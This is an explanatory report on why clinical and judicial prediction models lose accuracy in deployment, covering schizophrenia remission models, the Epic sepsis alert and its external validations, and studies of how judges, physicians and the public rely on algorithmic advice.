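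| Tested on | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training patients | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in another trial | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| The fifth trial, after training on four | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

About 34% of all the patients went into remission. If a model is equally good at recognizing patients who will go into remission and those who won't, a balanced accuracy of 0.72 means that a patient predicted to go into remission has a 57% chance of doing so. At 0.60 the chance is 44%, and at 0.54 it is 38%, only slightly above the 34% a doctor would expect without the model.

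The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with other definitions of improvement and with a random forest. In *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance*, Chekroud told Psychiatric News that many such models are "good at predicting the past". He compared small prediction studies to phase 1 drug trials, which doctors know not to get excited about.

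Two-thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 occurred within the original trial. That part is overfitting, and any competent held-out test would have exposed it. Changing trials accounts for the remaining 6 points, from 0.60 to 0.54. This loss is small in absolute terms, but the model was only 10 points better than guessing before the change.

### Why the predictions did not carry over

Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that the patients were too different, because a diagnosis of schizophrenia covers people at very different stages of illness. If so, a model should transfer better between similar trials. The three successful pairs did all come from the trials of adults aged 18 and over, but this pattern did not hold consistently under other definitions of improvement. The researchers found little sign that predictions carried over even between the most similar trials.

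Another explanation is that the trials did not record the right information, or enough of it. They lacked data on patients' social circumstances, which earlier research had found to predict outcomes in first-episode psychosis. This would explain why the model reached only 0.60 in its own trial, but it does not easily explain the further drop in other trials, since the same information was missing from all of them. Training the model on four trials, with several times as many patients, did not improve it.

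The remaining explanation is that outcomes depend on the context, such as how a trial recruits patients or what its treatment protocol requires. These are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model trained on one trial cannot learn their effects. A model trained on four trials has only four contexts to learn from. One reason to doubt this explanation is that the five trials were about as uniform as one could hope for, with similar sponsors, designs and measurements, and ordinary clinics would differ far more.

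The design can't separate differences between patients from differences in context, because both change whenever the trial changes. It also lacks a comparison to show whether changing trials was the problem. One could pool the patients from all the trials, then train and test on random groups of the same sizes as before. If the score were still 0.54, differences between trials would not be needed to explain it.

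### Too many predictors

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*. They obtained data from 18 placebo-controlled trials in the same archive, including the original five, with four-week results for 4,634 patients. They pooled the patients and drew random training and test groups of the same sizes as those in the leave-one-study-out analysis.

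They used only 33 predictors: 30 symptom ratings, age, sex, and whether the patient received a drug or a placebo. With these, the elastic net scored 0.58 and the random forest 0.61. They then added columns of random numbers until the elastic net had 217 predictors and the random forest 137, as many as Chekroud and colleagues had used. The scores fell to 0.54 and 0.53. The useful predictors were still there, but with so many useless ones added, the models picked up chance patterns. Statisticians call this the peaking phenomenon, because accuracy rises with the number of predictors, peaks, and then declines.

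This reproduces the disappointing result without a change of trial. It shows that an excess of predictors could have caused the failure, but doesn't prove that it did. The random columns contained no information, whereas the blood tests and medical histories they stood in for may have contained some. Hieronymus and colleagues had also chosen their 33 predictors partly because these had looked promising in preliminary analyses, which may make the shorter list look better than it is. Every elastic net score from the original leave-one-study-out analysis also fell within the range they considered plausible, with or without the random columns.

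Surplus predictors don't fully explain the original pattern either. Cross-validation also tests a model on patients it has not seen, and within a single trial the model had even fewer patients to learn from. The surplus should therefore have lowered the 0.60 as much as the 0.54. Some of the difference may exist only because Chekroud and colleagues tried 400 settings of the elastic net and reported the cross-validation score of the best one. The rest may be chance or a real difference between trials.

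The larger archive suggests that the trials differ modestly. Hieronymus and colleagues combined five types of model and tested the combination on each of 18 trials in turn, after training it on the other 17. In 16 of the 18 tests, the score was within the range expected from a random split of the patients. The combined model scored 0.60 with 384 training patients and 0.63 with 4,384. It scored 0.68 on three further trials not used in training.

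The gap is negative because the model did better on the new trials than on data like its training data. But those three trials were probably easier, since they had no placebo group and only 13% of patients were missing four-week results, compared with 31% in the training trials. The researchers add that the model may rely on the trivial fact that patients whose symptoms are already close to the threshold for remission need less improvement to reach it. They do not consider even 0.68 close to clinically useful.

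Patients without usable results would matter more if a clinic used such a model. The analysis left out 449 of the 1,962 people who enrolled in the original five trials because they had no usable four-week result, but a doctor would need predictions for patients like them too. Doctors might also change the treatment of patients with a poor forecast, and so change the outcomes. Testing on old trials cannot detect either problem.

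### Models that did transfer

Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, chose two very different groups of patients. One had 594 people with established schizophrenia, with an average age of 41, of whom 31% were in remission after three months. The other had 323 people in Europe in their first episode of psychosis, with an average age of 26 and a remission rate of 68%. The researchers trained a model on each group, using 91 predictors, and tested each model on the other group.

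The model trained on the older group had a balanced accuracy of 69.0% in cross-validation and 63.5% on the younger patients. The model trained on the younger group scored 62.4% in cross-validation and 65.7% on the older patients. On average, balanced accuracy fell by only about one point when the models were tested on the other group, even though the groups differed in age, stage of illness and remission rate. A version with fewer than ten predictors did about as well, scoring 65.3% on further patients from the trial of established schizophrenia, which fits the argument that a short list of predictors is enough.

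The result depends on what the models had to predict. They could predict how severe a patient's symptoms would be after three months, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.58 in the other group. They predicted the percentage improvement poorly, with correlations of 0.15 and 0.23 in cross-validation and 0.20 and 0.14 in the other group. People who are very ill at the start tend to be more ill later, and a model can learn this from any group of patients. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how much the patient will improve, which the models predicted poorly even in cross-validation.

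Other tests in psychiatry fall in between. *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning*, published in January 2025, concerns people at high risk of developing psychosis. Models trained on one dataset did better than chance on another, but were less accurate than on the original, and most had trouble identifying the people who later became ill. Their AUC was still above chance, so their ranking of patients may have transferred better than the cut-off for predicting that someone would become ill. If so, resetting the cut-off with a small amount of local data could recover some of the lost accuracy.

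The March 2025 study *Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression* trained models on 138 patients taking the antidepressant escitalopram, then tested the models on patients in another trial, some of whom took a related drug, sertraline, and some a placebo. This design could separate response to a drug from recovery in general. A model that predicted outcomes equally well in both groups would be identifying people who tend to get better whatever they take, so it would be of little use for choosing a drug.

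## The Epic sepsis model in American hospitals

Unlike the schizophrenia models, which were research projects that nobody used to treat patients, the Epic model was already warning of sepsis in hundreds of American hospitals when outside researchers first tested it. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, in which organs begin to fail. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one in three patients who die in hospital has it.

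Antibiotics and fluids work best when given early in sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But the first symptoms are vague, and the intensive care doctor Tom Valley says in Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that doctors "still miss a lot of patients with sepsis". To be useful, a warning has to come before staff have recognized the sepsis themselves.

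### From patient record to alert

Epic Systems sells software that many hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a sepsis model, built with data from three health care organizations. The model is a penalized logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a risk of sepsis. The features include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medicines, including antibiotics.

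The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 or 20 minutes. The score runs from 0 to 100, and *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, from the University of Michigan's health system, Michigan Medicine, describes it as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Suppose a patient scores 3 on admission, and overnight a faster pulse and an abnormal blood test raise her score to 7. If the hospital's cut-off is 6, the software alerts the staff. Epic recommended a cut-off between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine chose 6.

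### The Michigan test

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model in its own documents. In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent external validation, a test of the finished model on data not used to build it. They used the scores the software had calculated for 27,697 adults during 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.

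The researchers left out stays in which the software could have sent the staff an alert, because an alert can change the outcome it predicts, an effect called performative prediction. If a nurse responds with antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the test would count a successful warning as a false alarm. If the alert instead leads to extra tests that reveal a case nobody would otherwise have recorded, the model would look better than it is. In the remaining stays the staff saw no alerts, but the researchers could work out which alerts the software would have sent.

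The AUC was 0.63. With a cut-off of 6, the stays divide as follows:

| | Score reached 6 | Score stayed below 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all stays. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert in each stay. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that responding to every alert would have required 109 evaluations for each patient who would develop sepsis in the next four hours.

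Most of the correct warnings would also have been redundant. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 660 received antibiotics in good time without any alert. An alert might have helped the other 183, but the model flagged about 38 hospital stays for each such patient.

### Sicker patients are harder to tell apart

Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions.

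The mix of patients can greatly affect a model's AUC. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. The AUC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Of all the encounters, 68% were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted. Few of these people had sepsis, and ranking a patient with sepsis above one of them is comparatively easy.

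A hospital that includes many minor emergency visits in its test will report a higher AUC than a specialist centre, even if the model is equally good at judging any given patient. This difference in patient mix, called covariate shift, makes AUCs from different hospitals hard to compare. Michigan Medicine is an academic centre that treats many complicated cases, and its 2021 test covered admitted patients, so a low AUC was likely.

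### Two definitions of sepsis

Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so evaluating a model requires a definition that a computer can apply to old records. According to the University of Michigan, Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss cases. The Michigan team instead looked for clinical signs of infection and failing organs, using a definition closer to those of the CDC and Medicare, the federal health insurance programme.

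Dutta and colleagues measured the effect of the definition of sepsis by scoring the second version on the same patients under three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under Medicare's definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the most common in research, and 0.85 under the CDC's. This 0.09 range is about half the gap between Epic's highest figure for the first version, 0.83, and Michigan's 0.63, though the effect of a definition could differ between versions. Dutta and colleagues also note that a separate study of the first version, which used diagnostic codes, found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

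Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, given its definition. This part of the gap comes from a disagreement about what the model should predict, so a larger or more varied test using Epic's definition would not have revealed it.

When sepsis is judged to begin matters as much as which patients are judged to have it. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that gave four hours' warning of Sepsis-3 would therefore alert three hours after the clinicians' average recommended start time.

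### Inputs that record a doctor's suspicions

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, and a measurement of lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. She may also start antibiotics. These orders go into the patient's record, where a model can use them to predict sepsis. The prediction may be accurate, but the doctor learns only what she already suspected. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the outcome has leaked into the inputs.

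*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested for it using 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them, or 4.9%. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered cultures, lactate tests, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers took each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time, then moved the cutoff earlier.

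| Scores counted | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so staff could have done as well by picking patients at random. Blood culture orders made the most difference. Counting only scores from before a culture order lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, while doing the same for fluid orders lowered it only to 0.61.

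The Epic model's AUC may also have fallen because less data is available early in a stay. At the time of the first of the four orders, sepsis patients' records contained a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when the patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If those 9 points measure the effect of predicting earlier, the remaining 6 of the Epic model's 15-point drop come from its dependence on clinicians' actions. This split is rough, since nurses' assessments may also reflect suspicion of sepsis.

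Taking each patient's highest score also complicates the comparison. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after 5 hours, which is time for about 15 scores. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours, or about 258 scores, so they had many more chances of a high one. This makes the model look worse in the second row of the table. The method makes the model look better in the first row, because patients who developed sepsis stayed in hospital about three times as long as the others. It does reflect how alerts work, since a patient who stays longer has more chances to trigger one.

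All three rows use the same hospital and the same definition of sepsis, so neither can explain why the rows differ. The first two rows differ by 25 points, which is more than the gap between Epic's figures and the 2021 result. If Epic's test included late scores, that choice alone could have produced the gap. Nobody outside the company has varied the patients, the definition and the timing one at a time on Epic's original data, so how much each contributed to the gap remains unknown.

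### The second version

For the second version, Epic replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The company trained it to predict Sepsis-3 and let each health system refit it to local records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had refitted it, and also measured how well it predicted sepsis before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The last two columns of this table show the cut-off score a hospital would need to catch 60% of cases, and how often an alert at that cut-off would be right.

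| Health system | AUC before sepsis | AUC before clinicians' first orders | Cut-off that catches 60% | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The second version seems to no longer depend much on clinicians' suspicions. Restricting the test to scores from before the first orders lowered the AUC by at most 3 points, and correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, so by this measure there was little or no deployment gap.

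On the same patients, the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The second version did better at every site, but the first version's best score here was also far above the 0.63 from 2021. Much of the difference between 0.63 and MetroHealth's 0.92 is therefore probably due to easier patients and a different definition of sepsis. Half of MetroHealth's patients left within about five hours.

The results have other weaknesses. Sepsis-3 counts a case only if the patient received cultures and antibiotics, so an alert for a patient with sepsis whom the staff never treated would count as a false alarm. The test also left out sepsis cases that began in the first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable without one. These made up 30% of all cases at Michigan. The alerts were also live, so a doctor who ordered cultures and antibiotics because of an alert helped make it count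 as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates had not changed since the new model's introduction and the hospitals had already used alerts from the old one.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the last problem by hiding the model's scores from staff. The model's AUC of 0.89 on Sepsis-3 suggests that live alerts did not create the good results elsewhere. The AUC did not fall when they counted only scores from before orders for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, so the model may still depend partly on clinicians.

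False alarms are still common. At the cut-off that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the silent model flagged 21% of encounters, and 11% of those had sepsis. The figures from Michigan in 2021 were similar, at 18% and 12%, but the new model caught 82% of sepsis cases, compared with 33% in Michigan. Sepsis was also less than half as common among the new model's patients, which makes it harder to achieve a given positive predictive value.

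The burden looks heavier when each alert is counted separately, which is how nurses receive them. In the four health systems, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began in the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC for the second version of 0.86 based on each patient's highest score, but 0.62 based on every score.

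Many hospitals have not switched to the second version. According to Wong and colleagues, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used it in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the first. The first version's record remains poor. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review in which Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, combined 22 outside tests of several Epic models at 34 sites. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported.

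### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Duke University's hospitals use a different model, Sepsis Watch, which uses deep learning, a method based on large neural networks. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes how, in 2016, a team of specialists from several fields began designing a procedure for using it in the emergency department. The system updated each patient's risk every hour and checked every five minutes for patients who already met the criteria for sepsis.

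*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the Sepsis Watch model on records of 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, so a sepsis model can keep its accuracy at new hospitals.

However, sepsis is easiest to predict in emergency departments. At Mass General Brigham, Epic's second version predicted sepsis within the next eight hours with an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Sepsis Watch also did not solve the problem of false alarms. The area under its precision-recall curve, roughly the average positive predictive value across all cut-offs, was between 0.18 and 0.25 at Summa, compared with 0.24 for Epic's second version at Mass General Brigham.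 The two models were tested on different patients, so we cannot tell from these figures which is better.

### Whether patients benefit

An accurate alert helps only if it leads to better treatment, and there is less evidence on whether it does. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics when a hospital used the first version of Epic's model. However, Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic responded to critics in 2021 by citing lower mortality at Prisma Health, a hospital group in South Carolina. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study of the model in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after alerts began.

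They doubt that result because the study identified sepsis by billing codes. Suppose that before the alerts were introduced, 20 of 100 patients recorded as having sepsis died. The alerts then make staff more attentive, so staff record another 50 mild cases in patients who would have survived anyway. Mortality among recorded sepsis patients falls from 20% to 13%, even though no lives were saved. A trial that randomly assigned some wards or hospitals to use the alerts, and counted deaths among all patients, would avoid this problem.

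Inaccurate models may still do some good. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a model used for children in two emergency departments, where an alert prompted staff to meet and discuss the patient. The model was less accurate than its vendor had reported. Yet after its introduction, children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though the second difference could have been chance. The death rate among children with sepsis also fell, from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), but this too could have been chance. The study had no comparison group, so the meetings or some unrelated improvement may explain these changes.

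### Epic's reply and the case for local testing

In 2021 Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). It added that a cut-off of 6 was low, suitable for a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that a higher one would give fewer false alarms. It also denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see the full formula.

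The point about the cut-off is correct about false alarms, but it cannot explain the AUC of 0.63, which does not depend on any cut-off. Michigan's cut-off of 6 was also within the range Epic recommended. The model missed two-thirds of cases at that cut-off, and a higher one would have missed even more. Researchers quoted by EHRIntelligence found that higher cut-offs reduced false alarms but missed too many cases and delayed detection.

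Epic's reply to the Northwell review was stronger. The company told TechTarget that most of the 22 studies concerned its first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model can adapt to each site. It also said that the review's main conclusion, that hospitals should validate and customize such models locally, matched its own advice to customers.

Michigan and Emory, two of the four health systems, needed cut-offs of 14 and 37 respectively to catch 60% of sepsis cases, although both had refitted the model to their own patients. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have had fewer false alarms but missed more than 40% of its cases. A hospital can find the right cut-off by running the model for a few months without showing staff its alerts, then comparing the scores with what happened to patients. It should count only scores from before treatment and use the definition of sepsis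 that it cares about.

Changing the cut-off does not change how the model ranks patients. A model that ranks them badly needs retraining, which takes far more data. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters, which either of its two smallest hospitals would need about 20 years to collect alone. Small hospitals would therefore have to pool their records or use less data. The benefit of retraining is also unclear, because all four health systems had refitted the second version before using it, and Wong and colleagues had no results for the model without that step. The improvement could be due as much to the new algorithm or the new training definition.

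A local test can also go out of date. Michigan Medicine reports that when Covid-19 arrived in 2020, sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals jumped, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled elective surgery. A cut-off chosen in 2019 to keep the number of alerts manageable for staff would have produced too many within months.

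## Accurate advice in the hands of judges and patients

A hospital alert has no effect until a nurse or doctor acts on it. Similarly, most models that inform important decisions only produce a score or a suggestion, and a judge, doctor or patient then decides. In the loan example, the officers who overruled the model reduced the number of errors. But people can also add errors, so decisions may turn out worse than the test suggested even if the model remains as accurate.

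### People and AI together in 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

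The experiments used different tasks and scales, so the researchers converted every result into Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two average scores as a multiple of the spread in individual scores:

g = (1 − 3/(4N − 9)) × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation of the scores and N is the number of participants. The first factor is a correction that matters only in small samples. If the AI alone scores 80 points on a test, people using it average 77, and the standard deviation is 13, then g is −3/13, or −0.23.

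The researchers found the same result, on average, when they compared the combination with whichever of the two did better alone. The table shows how that result varied across the 370 effect sizes.

| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks that involve creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
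| The same, where the AI was stronger than the people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where the people were stronger than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |

A court that must by law leave the decision to a judge needs to know whether the judge does better with the AI than without it. The last row shows that, on average across the experiments, people did. An institution that is free to use a person, the AI or both needs to know whether the combination does better than the stronger of the two alone, and the first row shows that on average it did worse.

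In two experiments with the same design, combining people's judgment with an AI's improved on both only when people were more accurate than the AI. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. When they classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the advice is wrong. Explaining the AI's answer or stating its confidence made no significant difference on average.

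The better of the two is a demanding standard. Nobody knows for certain beforehand which one it will be, and picking the higher of two measured scores favours whichever was luckier in the experiment. The studies also predate the chatbots people use now, and only about a tenth of the effect sizes concerned creative tasks, where such chatbots might help most.

### Ignoring good advice and following bad

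Rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance, and following wrong advice is called over-reliance. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering, they saw the answer of CORA, a language model that looks up medical texts and cites them, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

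If nobody abandons an answer that the advice confirms, then

assisted accuracy = B + A × (share of cases where only the advice is right) + R × (share of cases where only the person is right)

B is the share of cases where the person and the advice are both right from the start. A is how often people accept correct advice that contradicts them, which was 64.3% in this study, and R is how often they resist wrong advice, which was 64.6%.

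CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians with CORA's advice were right in 608, which was better than they did without it but worse than CORA alone. If they had accepted all the correct advice and resisted all the wrong advice, they would have been right in 692 decisions, or 94%. Of the 84 avoidable errors, 61 came from under-reliance and 17 from over-reliance. In the other six, physicians gave up a correct answer that CORA shared.

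Physicians were more likely to accept CORA's advice, right or wrong, when they thought at least one cited source supported it. They accepted correct advice 77% of the time when they saw support and 34% of the time otherwise. They resisted wrong advice in only 8 of 23 cases when they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 when they didn't. Trusting the citations was reasonable, since CORA was right on 93% of questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 66% of the rest. But the researchers did not assign the citations at random, and a physician already inclined to agree with CORA may have been more likely to see support for its answer.

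Answering before seeing an AI's advice may protect people against over-reliance. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, a set of experiments on legal judgments, people stayed closer to the evidence if they gave their verdict before seeing wrong advice from an AI. The dermatologists also answered first, so their study may understate how often doctors would follow wrong advice if they saw it first. Training does not always prevent over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

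People might learn when to trust a model if they found out afterwards whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the pooled result and found that only 10 included experiments in which participants were given the correct answer after each case. A typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases without practice. Person and model together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when participants got feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse when they did not (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

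The contrast was sharper in experiments where the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and feedback gives them a way to tell. But no experiment in the collection varied the feedback, so some other difference between the studies could explain the contrast.

### A risk score for the bail judge

Judges rarely get such feedback. If a defendant stays in jail until trial, nobody learns whether he would have come to court or committed a crime if released. This is the selective labels problem, and it affects researchers too, since they cannot count the times a judge jailed someone who could safely have been released. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the system it is supposed to improve.

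In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by running a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge there either releases the person on a signature or requires cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers computed the scores and recommendation for every case but showed them to the judge in a random half.

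Suppose, with invented figures, that each half contains 1,000 people, and that the only misconduct that matters is a new crime:

| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then offended | 150 | 130 |
| Released, did not offend | 600 | 570 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 300 |

There are 20 fewer mistaken releases with the score. We can't count the unnecessary bail decisions directly, because we don't know how many of the 250 or the 300 people given bail would not have offended if released on a signature. But the assignment was random, so apart from chance the number of people who would not have offended if released this way, H, is the same in each column. The judge alone gave bail to H − 600 of them, and the judge with the score to H − 570, which is 30 more whatever H is. Total errors therefore rose by 10 per 1,000, although we don't know the total in either column.

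The general formula is

change in loss = (FN₁ − FN₀) + ℓ × (TN₀ − TN₁)

FN is the share of people who are released and offend, and TN is the share who are released and don't. Subscript 1 means with the score, and subscript 0 means without it. The weight ℓ is how bad an unnecessary bail decision is compared with a mistaken release. In the example, the score does harm if ℓ is 1 but helps if ℓ is one half, when the change is −20 + 15 = −5 per 1,000.

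The argument assumes that the score affects people only through the judge's decision, so a defendant must not hear about the score and change their behavior. It also assumes that seeing scores in some cases doesn't change how the judge decides the others. The researchers used only first arrests to make this more plausible, but a judge who sees hundreds of scores could still learn the pattern and apply it to cases without scores, which would hide some of the score's effect.

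The results come from interim data on 1,891 cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had, so seeing it changed few decisions. It also did not significantly change the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, and the estimates were fairly precise.

The PSA's advice was no better than the judge's own decisions. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. The judge did not release some people whom the PSA would have released, so how they would have behaved on release is unknown. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results that the PSA alone could have had. Even allowing for this uncertainty, the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail, and its error rate for violent crime would have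 been significantly higher than the judge's. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was also too harsh.

A judge who followed the PSA more closely would probably have made more mistakes. The preference for the judge depends only weakly on ℓ, the weight given to an unnecessary bail decision relative to a mistaken release. For violent crime, the judge alone was the better choice as long as ℓ was at least 0.35. For missed court dates the threshold was 1.63, and below it the data did not show which was better. The researchers also looked for kinds of case in which showing the score would help, and found a benefit only for people with high scores on all three risks. Showing it just for them would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point.

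In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk scores in courts and conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They found frequent overrides and little sign of over-reliance. In one laboratory study, participants who saw an algorithm's prediction changed their own in only 7% of cases. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies did find less incarceration and slightly less reoffending after courts adopted such tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

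Whether overriding the algorithm is a mistake depends on the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release people facing violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misbehaviour. Forcing every judge to follow the score would have improved the second group's decisions but made the first group's worse.

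### Chatbots and the public

Unlike a risk score, which takes its inputs from court records, a medical chatbot has only what its user types, so the user can lower its accuracy before it gives any advice. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what was wrong and what to do, with the help of a chatbot. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports that diagnostic accuracy was about 95% when the chatbots read the scenarios directly and about 35% when laypeople consulted them. A comparison group that used its usual sources of information did no worse than the people with chatbots.

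In the conversations, users often left out details that mattered, and their answers omitted some relevant conditions that the chatbots had named. Breda and colleagues attribute the loss largely to the first problem, incomplete or misrepresented information.

A woman might write that her calf has hurt since she went running, but leave out the ten-hour flight she took the day before. The chatbot reasonably suggests a strained muscle. A test scenario written by a doctor would have included the flight, and the chatbot might then have raised the possibility of a blood clot. The messages people write therefore differ from the test scenarios, which is a case of covariate shift. Users may also pick the wrong suggestion from a list of five that includes the right one, a separate problem that better information from them would not solve.

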